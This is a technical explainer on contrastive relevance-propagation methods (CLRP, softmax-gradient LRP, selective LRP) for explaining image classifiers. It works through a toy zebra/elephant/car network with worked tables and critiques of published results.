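The table also shows the legs reappearing as evidence for the car, the only class for which they have a positive value, even though they contribute least to it. This is unavoidable because the deviations $D_c$ sum to zero over the classes at every neuron and every pixel, so a neuron whose share is below average for one class is above average for another.

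### What a total of zero does to the heatmap

The propagation rules still conserve relevance, but the total is now zero. Gu and colleagues call a heatmap conservative if its pixel values add up to the target's logit. By that definition, plain LRP's heatmaps are conservative and CLRP's aren't, even though CLRP relies on conservation to give the target and the virtual class equal totals.

Clipping makes the total positive again, but not equal to the logit. Since every unit heatmap sums to 1 under the z+ and bounded rules, the clipped total is $z_t$ times the fraction of relevance that the target places differently from the average class. The clipped total is 2 for the zebra, or 40% of its logit of 5, and 1 for the elephant, or 25% of its logit of 4. With the three mixing layers added earlier, the zebra's clipped total would fall from 2 to 0.031, though rescaling the heatmap for display would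 hide this.

Iwana and colleagues see the zero total as an advantage because it prevents the penalties on many classes from outweighing the target. Under the z+ rule, it guarantees that some positive relevance remains unless the target's heatmap is identical to the average of the others.

A positive value in a clipped heatmap means that the target gives the pixel a larger share than the average of the other classes does. A zero can mean either that the pixel received no relevance or that the other classes gave it just as large a share. The clipped heatmap can therefore suggest what sets the zebra apart from the average class while leaving out pixels that support the zebra's score. In the example, removing the legs would lower the zebra's logit from 5 to 2, but the legs are zero in its clipped heatmap.

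### Reversing the target's weights

CLRP2 comes from contrastive excitation backpropagation, which *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced two years earlier. Ordinary excitation backpropagation applies the z+ rule to a probability of 1 at the output neuron.

For the contrastive version, Zhang and colleagues add a virtual "non-elephant" output whose incoming weights are those of the elephant output with their signs reversed. The elephant output passes probability to the neurons that support it, and the virtual output passes probability to the neurons that inhibit the elephant output. They subtract the second set of values from the first at the last hidden layer, propagate the difference down in a single backward pass, and clip the result at zero.

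They describe the effect as cancelling the neurons common to both signals and amplifying the discriminative ones, and *Excitation Backprop for RNNs* (2017) repeats this description. Nothing cancels directly below the output, because no weight is both positive and negative. The signals cancel further down, where both reach the same neurons. The subtraction doesn't amplify anything, since it can only lower a neuron's value or leave it unchanged. The discriminative neurons stand out because the values of the others have fallen, and rescaling then makes them brighter.

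The two signals need equal totals for this to work. Zhang and colleagues tested it with GoogLeNet on difficult Pascal VOC photographs, where the named object was small and another class was also present. They recorded how often the heatmap's maximum lay on the named object, which was 72.3% with contrast and 60.4% without. When they removed the normalisation at each neuron, the contrastive score fell to 41.6%. Normalising the two heatmaps only just before subtracting gave 58.1%.

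CLRP2 applies this construction to LRP. It starts from the logit instead of a probability, and it continues to the pixels with the bounded rule. Zhang and colleagues stopped at an intermediate layer, because their rule can't handle negative pixel values. Before clipping, the CLRP2 heatmap is

$$R = z_t\,(M_t - M_{\bar t}),$$

where $M_{\bar t}$ is the unit heatmap of the virtual output.

CLRP2 changes more than the initial relevance. Its virtual output doesn't exist in the original network, so it has to add a column, made from the reversed weights, to $T^{(L)}$, the top propagation matrix. VGG16 has 4,096 neurons in its last hidden layer and only 1,000 outputs, so relevance placed on the existing outputs can produce only a small part of the possible patterns in that layer. The virtual output's pattern will generally lie outside that part.

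In the original zebra example, CLRP2 leaves the plain heatmap, (2, 3, 0), unchanged. The zebra output has no negative weights, so the virtual output has no positive ones through which to pass relevance back. In the earlier variant, where the trunk neuron has a weight of −0.5 to zebra, the virtual output's pass gives (0, 0, 4). Subtracting this from the z+ heatmap gives (1.6, 2.4, −4). The legs stay positive, although they also support the elephant class. The trunk receives −4, although it lowered the logit by only 1, because the relevance of the inhibiting neurons must equal that of the supporting neurons in total magnitude.

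CLRP2 also depends on a rule that treats positive and negative contributions differently, whereas CLRP1 does not. Under LRP-0 or the epsilon rule, reversing all the target's weights changes the signs of both numerator and denominator, so the fractions of relevance passed back stay the same. The two heatmaps are then identical, and their difference is zero everywhere. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem when they applied their contrast to gradient magnitudes.

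CLRP1 and CLRP2 are not equivalent in general, since CLRP1 removes the legs in the zebra example and CLRP2 keeps them. Gu and colleagues found that the two located objects about equally well on VGG16 and took this as a sign of equivalence. However, the similar scores show only that the strongest relevance tended to fall on the same objects.

Contrastive heatmaps can also leave out much of the object. Zhang and colleagues drew a box around the brighter part of each heatmap and compared it with the true outline of the main object in ImageNet photographs. The box failed to match the object 57.0% of the time for contrastive heatmaps, compared with 38.7% for ordinary ones. They attribute this to contrastive heatmaps usually marking only the most discriminative part of an object.

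### Penalties on absent classes

Iwana and colleagues object to CLRP1's equal penalties and illustrate the problem with a three-output toy network. A hidden neuron strongly supports the target but also feeds the other two outputs. The penalties from those two outputs cancel all of the neuron's relevance, and the remaining relevance goes to the wrong input.

The elephant's legs disappear in much the same way. If a fraction $w$ of the total penalty goes to zebra and the rest to car, the legs receive $-1 + 1.6w$, which is positive only if zebra gets more than 62.5% of the penalty. Equal penalties give zebra 50%, so the legs receive $-0.2$.

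With 1,000 classes, equal weighting gives a rival class that is in the picture only 0.1% of the total penalty. Suppose the network had 998 absent classes, all with the car's unit heatmap. The elephant's values would be about (−0.002, −0.998, 1). The legs end up almost a full unit below zero, while the stripes, which are the best evidence for the rival animal, receive almost no penalty. Softmax-gradient LRP addresses this by weighting the penalties by probability.

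Subtracting an average has little effect in some other methods. *Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) studied gradient-based contrastive explanations, and *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) repeated its experiments. One comparison used Grad-CAM, which weights a layer's activation maps by gradients, on four bird photographs for which at least three species were plausible according to the network's output. Subtracting the average of the other classes left the heatmaps almost unchanged. Subtracting only the highest-scoring other class gave the top two classes exactly opposite heatmaps.

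Eriksson and colleagues attribute the weak effect of the average to the tiny factor on each of the other classes. CLRP1 has the same tiny factor, so the factor can't be the whole explanation. Heatmaps with positive and negative values probably cancel one another when averaged over many classes, leaving little to subtract. Heatmaps from the z+ rule have no negative values and look alike, so their average is the large common pattern that CLRP1 needs to remove. If so, CLRP1 should make less difference with composites that already produce negative relevance near the output.

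Sixt and colleagues describe a version of CLRP in which the penalties are unequal, because the second heatmap starts from the other classes' own logits. Each heatmap is also divided by its sum before the subtraction. For the elephant this gives (−0.333, 0.083, 0.25), so the legs stay slightly positive, whereas CLRP1 makes them negative.

### Similar classes and negative logits

Gu and colleagues concede that CLRP heatmaps for similar classes are still similar. Iwana and colleagues report that CLRP seemed to have more trouble with classes like the water ouzel, which is one of about 60 bird classes in ImageNet. This may be because CLRP1 penalizes all other classes equally, so the other 59 bird classes carry only about 6% of the negative relevance. If every bird class gives a beak the same share of relevance and no other class gives it any, the beak keeps about 94% of its relevance, although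 it doesn't help distinguish one bird from another. Legs vanish in the zebra example because all three classes use them. CLRP1 therefore tends to remove features that most classes share but keep those that only a few similar classes share.

A negative target logit reverses the whole heatmap, because it makes the target's initial relevance negative and every other class's positive. Suppose the trunk neuron had a weight of −1 to car, making the car's logit 1 − 2 = −1. The z+ rule ignores the negative weight, so the car's unit heatmap is still (0, 1, 0). CLRP1 then gives (0.2, −0.325, 0.125), and after clipping, the stripes and the trunk appear as evidence for the car. Plain LRP gives (0, −1, 0), which becomes a blank heatmap after clipping.

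The classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so the sign of a single logit is arbitrary. Adding 10 to the bias of every output would leave all the probabilities and all the z+ unit heatmaps unchanged, but it would raise the car's logit to 9, and its CLRP1 heatmap would no longer be reversed. Starting with a relevance of 1 on the target and $-1/(N-1)$ on each other class avoids the reversal. For targets with positive logits, this gives the same heatmap as CLRP1 once both are scaled for display.

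### Hidden neurons and activation maps

Gu and colleagues also used CLRP2 on the eight hidden neurons whose plain LRP heatmaps for the toyshop picture had looked almost the same. With CLRP2, three responded mainly to a toy lion, a gorilla and a monkey. Others marked an elephant's eye, a bird and a panda, and the last two both marked a tiger.

The contrastive LRP paper rules out CLRP1 for hidden neurons because the rest of the layer can't represent the opposite of what a neuron detects. Hidden neurons don't have to compete the way classes compete for probability, so two of them can respond to the same tiger. CLRP2 needs only the neuron's own incoming weights. It starts from the neuron's activation, which is positive for any active neuron, so the heatmap can't come out reversed.

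To check the heatmaps, they covered a 9 by 9 pixel patch around each heatmap's brightest point with average colours and measured all eight activations again. The largest drop was often in the neuron whose heatmap was brightest there, and some neurons switched off completely. Covering the patch for either of the two tiger neurons had the same effect. They report similar results for other neurons and patch sizes. The test supports the location of each heatmap's peak but doesn't check the rest.

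*Relevance-CAM* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) uses CLRP1 to compute class activation maps, which combine the activation maps of a convolutional layer into one heatmap, with a weight for each channel. Grad-CAM gets these weights from gradients, which become noisy in earlier layers. Relevance-CAM gets them from relevance instead. It starts with the same initial values as CLRP1, $z_t$ on the target class and $-z_t/(N-1)$ on every other class, and propagates relevance back to the chosen layer. Each channel's weight is the sum of its relevance over all positions.

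Lee and colleagues chose the contrastive start because plain LRP distinguishes poorly between classes in pictures with several objects. They interpret a channel's summed relevance as its contribution to the target's score, which is correct for plain LRP but not for the CLRP1 start. With that start, the channel weights sum to zero as long as the rules conserve relevance, so a positive weight means that the channel matters more to the target than to the average class. The positions in the final heatmap come from the activation maps, so the relevance only has to rank the channels well.

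In a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, Relevance-CAM separated the animals even in the first block of layers of ResNet-50. For 2,000 ImageNet images, Lee and colleagues kept only the half of each image with the highest heatmap values and measured the average percentage drop in the target class's probability. At the second block, the drop was 39.0% for Relevance-CAM and 74.9% for Grad-CAM. At the last block, it was 21.5% and 23.1%, respectively. Relevance-CAM differs from Grad-CAM both in using relevance and in initializing it contrastively, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the gain comes from CLRP1.

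## Weighting the other classes by probability: softmax-gradient LRP

Contrastive LRP penalises the car class as heavily as the elephant class, even when the photograph contains an elephant and no car. Softmax-gradient LRP (SGLRP), which Iwana and colleagues presented at a computer vision workshop in 2019, makes each penalty proportional to the class's softmax probability. The penalties come from the gradient of softmax, which measures how much the target's probability changes when a logit changes slightly.

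### The gradient of softmax

Let $E = \sum_k e^{z_k}$, so that the target's probability is $p_t = e^{z_t}/E$. The logit of another class $n$ appears only in the denominator, and differentiating with respect to it gives

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial z_n} = -\frac{e^{z_t} e^{z_n}}{E^2} = -p_t\, p_n.$$

The target's own logit appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so the quotient rule gives

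$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial z_t} = \frac{e^{z_t} E - e^{z_t} e^{z_t}}{E^2} = p_t (1 - p_t).$$

In the zebra example, the zebra has probability 0.721 and the elephant 0.265, so the derivative of the zebra's probability with respect to the elephant's logit is −0.191. Raising the elephant's logit by 0.1 should therefore lower the zebra's probability by about 0.019, which is close to the exact drop of 0.020.

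SGLRP uses these derivatives as the initial relevance:

$$r_c = \begin{cases} p_t (1 - p_t) & \text{if } c = t,\\ -p_t\, p_c & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The rest of the procedure, including the final clipping, is the same as for CLRP.

Iwana and colleagues prefer the probability to the logit because they want the propagated values to relate directly to how probable the class is. They consider CLRP's penalties arbitrary and call their own more natural. Like CLRP, SGLRP gives the target as much relevance as it takes from the other classes, because the other probabilities add up to $1 - p_t$. Their main argument is that when a photograph shows several objects, the class of a second object tends to have a higher probability than classes that are absent, so SGLRP penalises it more.

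### The target minus a weighted average

The target's entry is $p_t - p_t^2$, so we can think of the target as receiving $p_t$ and then paying a penalty of $p_t\,p_t$ like every other class. The heatmap before clipping is therefore

$$R = p_t\Big(M_t - \sum_c p_c M_c\Big),$$

where the sum runs over all classes, including the target. This is the target's unit heatmap minus the probability-weighted average of all the unit heatmaps, multiplied by $p_t$. Moving the target's own term out of the sum gives a form that is easier to compare with CLRP1:

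$$R = p_t(1-p_t)\Big(M_t - \sum_{n \ne t} \alpha_n M_n\Big), \qquad \alpha_n = \frac{p_n}{1-p_t} = \frac{e^{z_n}}{\sum_{k \ne t} e^{z_k}}.$$

The weights $\alpha_n$ are the probabilities that softmax would give the other classes if the target class did not exist, so they add up to 1. CLRP1 has the same form, with $\alpha_n = 1/(N-1)$ for each of them and $z_t$ as the factor in front.

Gradient-based methods already used this kind of subtraction. *Grad-CAM++* (2017) expands the gradient of a softmax probability as $p_t$ times the difference between the gradient of the target's logit and the probability-weighted average of all the logits' gradients. Eriksson and colleagues add that backpropagating from a probability was already common practice. SGLRP instead applied the weights to relevance, which it then propagated through the lower layers with LRP's rules.

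In the three-class example, SGLRP gives these values:

| Target | Initial relevance (zebra, elephant, car) | Stripes, legs, trunk | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | (0.201, −0.191, −0.010) | (0.080, −0.033, −0.048) | (0.080, 0, 0) |
| Elephant | (−0.191, 0.195, −0.004) | (−0.077, 0.028, 0.049) | (0, 0.028, 0.049) |
| Car | (−0.010, −0.004, 0.013) | (−0.004, 0.005, −0.001) | (0, 0.005, 0) |

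Under SGLRP, only the stripes stay positive in the explanation for zebra, as under CLRP1, but the legs now stay positive in the explanation for elephant, at a lower value than the trunk. The legs stay positive only if zebra makes up more than 62.5% of the penalty for elephant. Zebra's share is 50% under CLRP1 and 98% under SGLRP.

The legs still count as evidence for the car because, much as under CLRP1, the unclipped SGLRP values for all the classes add up to zero at every neuron and pixel.

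Under SGLRP, the number of absent classes matters only through their combined probability. If 998 car-like classes shared the car's probability of 0.013, the elephant's values would stay the same. But if each of the 998 had the car's logit of 1, they would make up 95% of the elephant's penalty, and the legs would have negative relevance again. The zebra's logit would have to exceed theirs by about 7.4 to keep the legs positive. SGLRP therefore solves the problem of absent classes only when the network assigns them a low combined probability.

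The weights on the other classes also depend on the scale of the logits. Dividing every output weight by 10 leaves the ranking of the classes and the unit heatmaps unchanged, but it lowers the zebra's part of the elephant's penalty from 98% to 60%, so the legs become slightly negative. Shrinking the logits further brings the weights closer to CLRP1's equal ones, while enlarging them moves nearly all of the penalty to the highest-scoring rival. Two networks that rank the classes identically can therefore produce different SGLRP heatmaps if one is more confident.

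When a class has many similar classes, SGLRP removes more of the relevance of their shared features than CLRP does. If the network gives the other bird classes 90% of the probability not assigned to water ouzel, they account for 90% of the penalty, compared with about 6% under CLRP1. The beak, which all the birds share, would then keep 10% of its relevance instead of 94%. This may explain why SGLRP tended to look better than CLRP on such classes. It also means the heatmap concentrates on how a water ouzel differs from other birds and may leave out most of what makes it look like a bird.

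### Two classes, confident predictions and improbable targets

With two classes, both methods assign the whole penalty to the target's one rival. The SGLRP heatmap is $p_1 p_2 (M_1 - M_2)$ and the CLRP1 heatmap is $z_1 (M_1 - M_2)$, so they are identical after rescaling if the target's logit is positive. A negative target logit reverses the CLRP1 heatmap but never the SGLRP heatmap, whatever the number of classes, because $p_t(1-p_t)$ is always positive. In the variant where the car's logit is −1, CLRP1 marks the stripes and the trunk as evidence for the car, whereas SGLRP marks only the legs.

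Wang and Wang use the two-class case to argue for contrast in general. A binary classifier can have either two outputs with softmax or one output with a sigmoid, which converts a single score into a probability. They prove that, when the networks are trained by gradient descent, the difference between the two outputs' weights is equivalent to the single output's weights. A one-output network, like the one in the original LRP paper, therefore already has the comparison between classes built into its weights, but for a two-output network the explanation has to add it.

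The factor $p_t(1-p_t)$ is largest at a probability of 0.5, where it equals 0.25, and shrinks towards zero as the network becomes certain. At a probability of 0.99 or 0.01, it is 0.0099. Adding 10 to the bias of the zebra output raises the zebra's probability from 0.721 to 0.99998 and lowers its initial relevance from 0.201 to 0.0000175. The z+ unit heatmaps don't change, and neither do the weights $\alpha_n$, which don't involve the target's logit. So after rescaling to make the largest value 1, the heatmap is (1, −0.40, −0.60) in both cases.

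This shrinking matters more for some other methods. In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) argue mostly for gradients of probabilities, but they suggest logits for methods like Grad-CAM because the gradients of a nearly certain probability tend to vanish. They found that using the logarithm of the probability instead made a barely visible difference to Grad-CAM. This is expected, since taking the logarithm only divides the gradient by $p_t$, which changes its scale and not its pattern. It would also change only the scale in SGLRP. However, the brightness of an SGLRP heatmap is misleading before rescaling because, all else being equal, a zebra with probability 50% gets a heatmap 25 times brighter than one with probability 99%.

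Rounding can still spoil the pattern. Neural-network software commonly uses single-precision numbers, which have a spacing of about 0.00000006 just below 1. When the target's probability is 0.999999, rounding can change $1 - p_t$ by up to 3%. The positive and negative relevance then no longer balance, and part of the pattern common to all classes returns. When the other probabilities add up to less than about 0.00000003, $p_t$ rounds to exactly 1. The target then starts with zero relevance while the penalties survive, and clipping leaves a blank heatmap. Starting with 1 on the target and $-\alpha_n$ on each other class avoids both problems and produces the same rescaled heatmap. (This start is the gradient of the target's log-odds.)

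When the network is confident in its prediction, the rescaled heatmap contrasts the target with the most probable other classes, even if their probabilities are tiny. Suppose the network gives the zebra a probability of 0.9999, a horse 0.00008 and the elephant 0.00001. The horse gets 80% of the penalty and the elephant 10%, although the photograph contains an elephant and no horse. SGLRP would mostly show how the zebra differs from a horse. The argument that SGLRP directs the penalty at other objects in the picture therefore holds only if the network gives those objects' classes more probability than it gives to lookalikes of the target.

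Comparing a class with several rivals can reveal things that a comparison with one rival misses. Wang and Wang apply the same weights $\alpha_n$ to Grad-CAM for a bird photograph in which the head supports both the top class, groove-billed ani, and the third-ranked class, shiny cowbird. Their weighted heatmaps show that the head contributes more to the cowbird. Subtracting only the highest-scoring rival does not show this, because the comparison for the ani then leaves out the cowbird.

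When the target's probability is instead close to zero, the penalties follow the probabilities of the other classes almost exactly. If one of those classes has nearly all the probability, the heatmap is close to $p_t (M_t - M_{\text{winner}})$. If the zebra had a probability close to 1, the car's heatmap would be proportional to (−0.4, 0.4, 0), which is the car's unit heatmap minus the zebra's.

The rescaled heatmap doesn't show that such a target is improbable. In the three-class example, the car's largest value is 17 times smaller than the zebra's, but rescaling makes them equally bright. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) tests class activation maps with such a target. The photograph shows a tiger cat and a boxer dog, and the target is the network's least probable class, an orchid called the yellow lady's slipper. Cai's criterion is that the heatmap should avoid both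 animals. SGLRP partly meets this criterion by subtracting the winner's heatmap. But the values in the SGLRP heatmap add up to zero, so unless they are all zero, some pixels remain positive, and rescaling makes them look like strong evidence for an orchid.

### A sensitivity used as a contribution

Wang and Wang object that using the softmax gradient only as initial relevance is "insufficiently justified". LRP distributes an amount, such as the zebra's logit of 5, but the softmax gradient is a rate of change. The gradient's entries add up to zero, so the SGLRP heatmap doesn't divide the zebra's probability of 0.721 among the inputs, even approximately.

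LRP-0 shows what is missing. Its plain heatmap for class $n$, $z_n M_n$, is the input multiplied by the gradient of that class's logit, so by the chain rule the input multiplied by the gradient of the probability is

$$\sum_n \frac{\partial p_t}{\partial z_n}\, z_n M_n.$$

To reproduce this, the initial relevance must be $z_n$ times the softmax gradient. SGLRP omits the factor $z_n$, so it combines the gradient with each feature's share of a logit rather than the amount the feature contributes to that logit.

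Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have softmax functions in their inner layers, and a variant of LRP called AttnLRP has a rule for passing relevance through them. According to *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025), the rule comes from a first-order Taylor expansion, the same idea as in deep Taylor decomposition. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, prove that it is equivalent to multiplying the input by the gradient. If softmax turns inputs $x_i$ into outputs $s_i$ with relevance $R_{s_i}$, the rule is

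$$R_{x_i} = x_i\Big(R_{s_i} - s_i \sum_j R_{s_j}\Big).$$

We can apply this rule at the output of an image classifier, starting with relevance $p_t$ on the target's probability and none on the others. The target's logit then receives $z_t\,p_t(1-p_t)$ and each other logit receives $-z_n\,p_t\,p_n$. SGLRP starts from the same values without the logit factors $z_t$ and $z_n$.

The factor makes a visible difference in the zebra example. The table below compares both versions with the actual drop in probability when one sets a hidden neuron's activation to zero:

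| Target and measure | Stripes | Legs | Trunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra, SGLRP | 0.080 | −0.033 | −0.048 |
| Zebra, with the factor $z_n$ | 0.402 | 0.019 | −0.191 |
| Zebra, drop when removed | 0.462 | 0.056 | −0.145 |
| Elephant, SGLRP | −0.077 | 0.028 | 0.049 |
| Elephant, with the factor $z_n$ | −0.383 | 0.007 | 0.195 |
| Elephant, drop when removed | −0.440 | 0.021 | 0.148 |

SGLRP wrongly gives the zebra's legs negative relevance. Legs contribute 3 to both the zebra's logit and the elephant's, so they hardly affect the choice between the two animals, but they slightly favour both over the car. Removing them lowers the zebra's probability from 0.721 to 0.665. Their relevance is negative because SGLRP subtracts shares, and 3 is 60% of the zebra's logit but 75% of the elephant's. For the elephant, SGLRP gives the legs the correct sign, unlike CLRP1, but exaggerates their relevance. They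 get 57% as much relevance as the trunk, although removing them has only 14% as much effect.

Under the z+ rule, restoring the factor $z_n$ stops the pattern common to all classes from cancelling. For the zebra, the initial relevance becomes (1.005, −0.766, −0.010), which adds up to 0.230 instead of zero. After the three mixing layers from the earlier example, the zebra's heatmap would be (0.082, 0.076, 0.072), which is nearly uniform and gives the trunk positive relevance for the zebra. SGLRP would give (0.0013, −0.0005, −0.0007), where only the stripes are positive. Omitting $z_n$ is hard to defend as a decomposition of the probability, but it lets SGLRP separate the classes when the propagation rule makes their heatmaps almost identical.

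The omission also weakens one of the best arguments for starting from the probability. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and Lerma and Lucas point out that this amount can depend on the image. Two networks can therefore give identical probabilities but have very different logit gradients. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this by altering a network so that all its logits depend strongly on one corner of the last pooling layer. This distorted the Grad-CAM heatmaps computed from logits, but not those computed from probabilities. The paper says similar considerations apply to LRP.

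SGLRP has only part of this protection. Suppose we add 1 to each of the trunk neuron's weights to the three outputs. All three logits rise by 2, and the probabilities stay the same. Plain LRP for the zebra changes from (2, 3, 0) to (2, 3, 2), so the trunk becomes evidence for the zebra. The input multiplied by the gradient of the probability doesn't change. The SGLRP values change from (0.080, −0.033, −0.048) to (0.057, −0.013, −0.045), but the trunk remains negative. SGLRP's initial relevance stays the same, but the unit heatmaps change because the neurons' shares of each logit have changed.

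### Results on photographs

Iwana and colleagues compared VGG16 heatmaps from plain LRP, CLRP, SGLRP and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation for finer detail. They chose zebra photographs to match those in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*. Both CLRP and SGLRP picked out the zebras, but the researchers judged that SGLRP outlined them more clearly, with less background noise and less overlap with other animals.

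They then used each photograph's ImageNet label as the target. For "spider web", SGLRP removed the spider almost entirely from the heatmap. For "submarine" it removed a person and some buildings, and for "banjo" some guitars and a chair. One would expect these results if the removed objects' classes had much of the remaining probability. The network may still use the spider to recognise the web, because a spider that raises the web's logit can vanish from the heatmap if it makes up a larger share of the logits for the spider classes.

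The zebra heatmaps looked similar on ResNet152 and DenseNet121. On InceptionV3, all three LRP methods gave very sparse heatmaps, which Iwana and colleagues tentatively attribute to the network's complex structure. Because the three methods differ only in the initial relevance, the sparseness probably comes from the unit heatmaps, in which case no choice of initial relevance would remove it.

These comparisons were all made by eye on a few selected photographs, and the heatmaps show only positive values. A sharper outline could come from better separation of the classes or simply from clipping more of the image. In the same paper's quantitative tests, SGLRP scored better than plain LRP and CLRP.

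Iwana and colleagues also report that SGLRP does poorly on two kinds of photograph. One is a photograph that the target fills completely, such as a close-up of an odometer. They don't explain this failure, but it probably occurs because the total relevance is zero. If the target's relevance and the other classes' relevance all fall on the same object, subtracting one from the other must make parts of that object negative, unless everything cancels. Clipping then leaves only the parts where the target's share of relevance is larger than the other classes' share, although the whole object may support the prediction.

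SGLRP also has trouble when the target is a minor part of the photograph, as with "chocolate sauce". The SGLRP paper's explanation is that the other classes overwhelm the target. This can happen on the pixels of the sauce, though not in total, because the penalties add up to exactly as much as the target receives. It happens if the target's unit heatmap puts most of its relevance on the more prominent objects and the other classes' heatmaps give the sauce at least as large a share. CLRP failed in the same way on these photographs, so the way SGLRP weights the classes isn't the cause.

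## Selecting by positive gradients: selective LRP

CLRP and SGLRP separate classes by subtraction, which *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations* (2023) criticizes for often removing important parts of the target, sometimes the entire object. Selective LRP (SLRP) instead filters relevance by the sign of a gradient.

Jung, Han and Choi (2021) proposed selective LRP (SLRP) for convolutional and recurrent networks in *Explaining CNN and RNN Using Selective Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. In the abstract, they describe it as combining relevance-based and gradient-based methods to produce a clearer heatmap than existing methods. They also mention limitations in earlier versions of LRP, but the abstract doesn't specify the versions or the limitations, and it contains no formula. Xiao and Duan (2025) describe SLRP in more detail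 in *An explainable multi-task deep learning framework for crash severity prediction*, where they apply it to a network that predicts the severity of road accidents. The scheme below is reconstructed from their second-hand account, so Jung and colleagues' own equations may differ.

### A gate at every neuron

SLRP lets a neuron receive relevance only if the gradient of the target's output with respect to the neuron's activation is positive. The calculation uses only positive values, as in the z+ rule. Xiao and Duan describe the starting value as the output probability and mention no penalties on other classes. In this form, SLRP mainly changes the propagation rule, whereas CLRP1 and SGLRP change only the initial relevance.

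If the gradient is that of the target's logit, LRP-0 gives each neuron a relevance equal to its activation times this gradient. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so an active neuron passes the gate exactly when LRP-0 would give it positive relevance. SLRP then uses the sign of the LRP-0 relevance to select neurons and the z+ rule to determine how much relevance they receive.

To see the effect, we can take the variant of the zebra network in which the trunk neuron has a weight of −0.5 to zebra, and add a layer below the hidden one. The new layer has three neurons:

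- Stripe edges, with activation 2, feed the stripes neuron with weight 1.
- Hooves, with activation 2.5, feed the legs neuron with weight 1.
- Grey skin, with activation 2, feeds the trunk neuron with weight 1 and the legs neuron with weight 0.25.

The hidden activations are still 2, 3 and 2, and the zebra's logit is 4. Grey skin raises that logit by 0.5 through the legs and lowers it by 1 through the trunk, so its net contribution is −0.5 and its gradient is −0.25. The z+ rule follows only the route through the legs and counts grey skin as evidence for the zebra. The gate removes it, but the result depends on what happens to its share:

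| Method, starting from the zebra's logit | Stripe edges | Hooves | Grey skin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 4 |
| z+ rule | 1.6 | 2 | 0.4 | 4 |
| z+ rule with gate, share deleted | 1.6 | 2 | 0 | 3.6 |
| z+ rule with gate, share passed to the other inputs | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0 | 4 |

Xiao and Duan's wording is ambiguous about which of the two gated versions is SLRP. The z+ rule can also give relevance to a pixel whose effects on the output cancel across different paths. Both versions remove this relevance because the gradient for such a pixel is zero.

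### Different gates for different classes

For the elephant, grey skin has a gradient of 0.25 through the legs and 0.5 through the trunk. The total is positive, so the gate that is closed for the zebra is open for the elephant. SLRP's propagation matrices and the set of neurons that receive relevance therefore depend on the target. In plain LRP, that set hardly changes between classes. SLRP's matrices still have no negative entries, so their product over many layers may still converge to a single pattern, but that pattern can differ between targets.

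The gate can't remove features that support both classes. Hooves have a gradient of 1 for both the zebra and elephant logits, so they stay in both heatmaps, with at least half of the relevance in each. Directly below the output layer, a gate based on the logit changes nothing, because the gradient there is the weight and the z+ rule already excludes negative weights.

A gate based on the softmax probability behaves differently. Xiao and Duan refer only to the gradient of the "target class output", which could mean either. In the original three-neuron network, where the trunk has no weight to zebra, the gradient of the zebra's probability with respect to legs is 0.006. It is positive only because legs contribute less to the car's score than to the two animals' scores. The gate depends only on the gradient's sign, so legs keep 60% of the zebra's relevance. Without the car class, which has a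 probability of only 0.013, the gradient would be exactly zero and legs would disappear from both animals' heatmaps.

With the car as the target, all three gradients of the probability are negative, so the heatmap is blank. This is reasonable because removing the legs would raise the car's probability from 0.013 to 0.090. But CLRP1 and SGLRP, whose values must add up to zero, mark the legs as evidence for the car.

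Xiao and Duan's results raise some doubt about how well SLRP separates outputs. They used 9,957 accident records from Shaanxi Province in China and ranked the five most important factors for fatalities, injuries and property loss. With SLRP, fatalities and injuries had the same top five factors in a different order: road condition, time of day, wet surface, road alignment and alcohol. With SHAP, a method based on Shapley values from game theory, the two lists shared only the time of day. The overlap doesn't prove a fault in SLRP, because fatal and injury accidents may have the same causes and these outputs are separate tasks, not rival classes in one softmax. Xiao and Duan judged SHAP the most effective of the four methods they compared.

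### What a sign leaves out

If SLRP deletes the share of every closed neuron, it breaks conservation, and the losses compound. Losing 10% at each of 16 layers would leave about 19% of the initial relevance. Rescaling the heatmap hides the overall loss, but some regions lose more than others, so their relative brightness changes. Passing the share to the other inputs avoids the loss unless all of a neuron's positive contributions come from neurons with closed gates, because then no input can receive its relevance.

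The gate also removes evidence against the target. Grey skin counts against the zebra, and LRP-0 gives it −0.5, but the gated heatmap gives it the same value as a neuron with no effect. The final clipping in CLRP and SGLRP also hides negative values, but one can still inspect them in the heatmap before clipping. A gated z+ heatmap that starts from a positive value has no negative values.

The gate can also make relevance sensitive to noise, because relevance jumps when a gradient changes sign. Suppose the trunk neuron had a bias of −1.99, which would reduce its activation from 2 to 0.01. The gradient for grey skin would still be −0.25, so its gate would stay closed. If the grey skin became 1% fainter, the trunk neuron would switch off, the gradient would change to 0.25, and grey skin would receive a relevance of about 0.5, out of a zebra logit of roughly 5. The z+ rule without a gate would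 give it about 0.5 in both cases.

Deep networks have many such switches, and SLRP sets its gates by the same erratic gradients that Samek and colleagues blame for noisy LRP-0 heatmaps. This would do little damage if neurons with near-zero gradients carried little relevance, but the z+ rule doesn't guarantee that, as the legs show.

In recurrent networks, hidden activations often come from the tanh function and can be negative, so a positive contribution can have a negative gradient. For example, an activation of −0.5 with a gradient of −1 contributes +0.5 to a linear output, but a gate based only on the gradient's sign would exclude it. The same problem arises with preprocessed pixels, which can also be negative. Checking the sign of activation times gradient would avoid this, but Jung and colleagues don't describe in the abstract how they treated recurrent networks.

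### Guided backpropagation drops gradients too

Guided backpropagation computes a gradient by the chain rule, but sets negative gradient values to zero at every ReLU before continuing to the layer below. Its heatmap shows this modified gradient and doesn't divide a score among the inputs.

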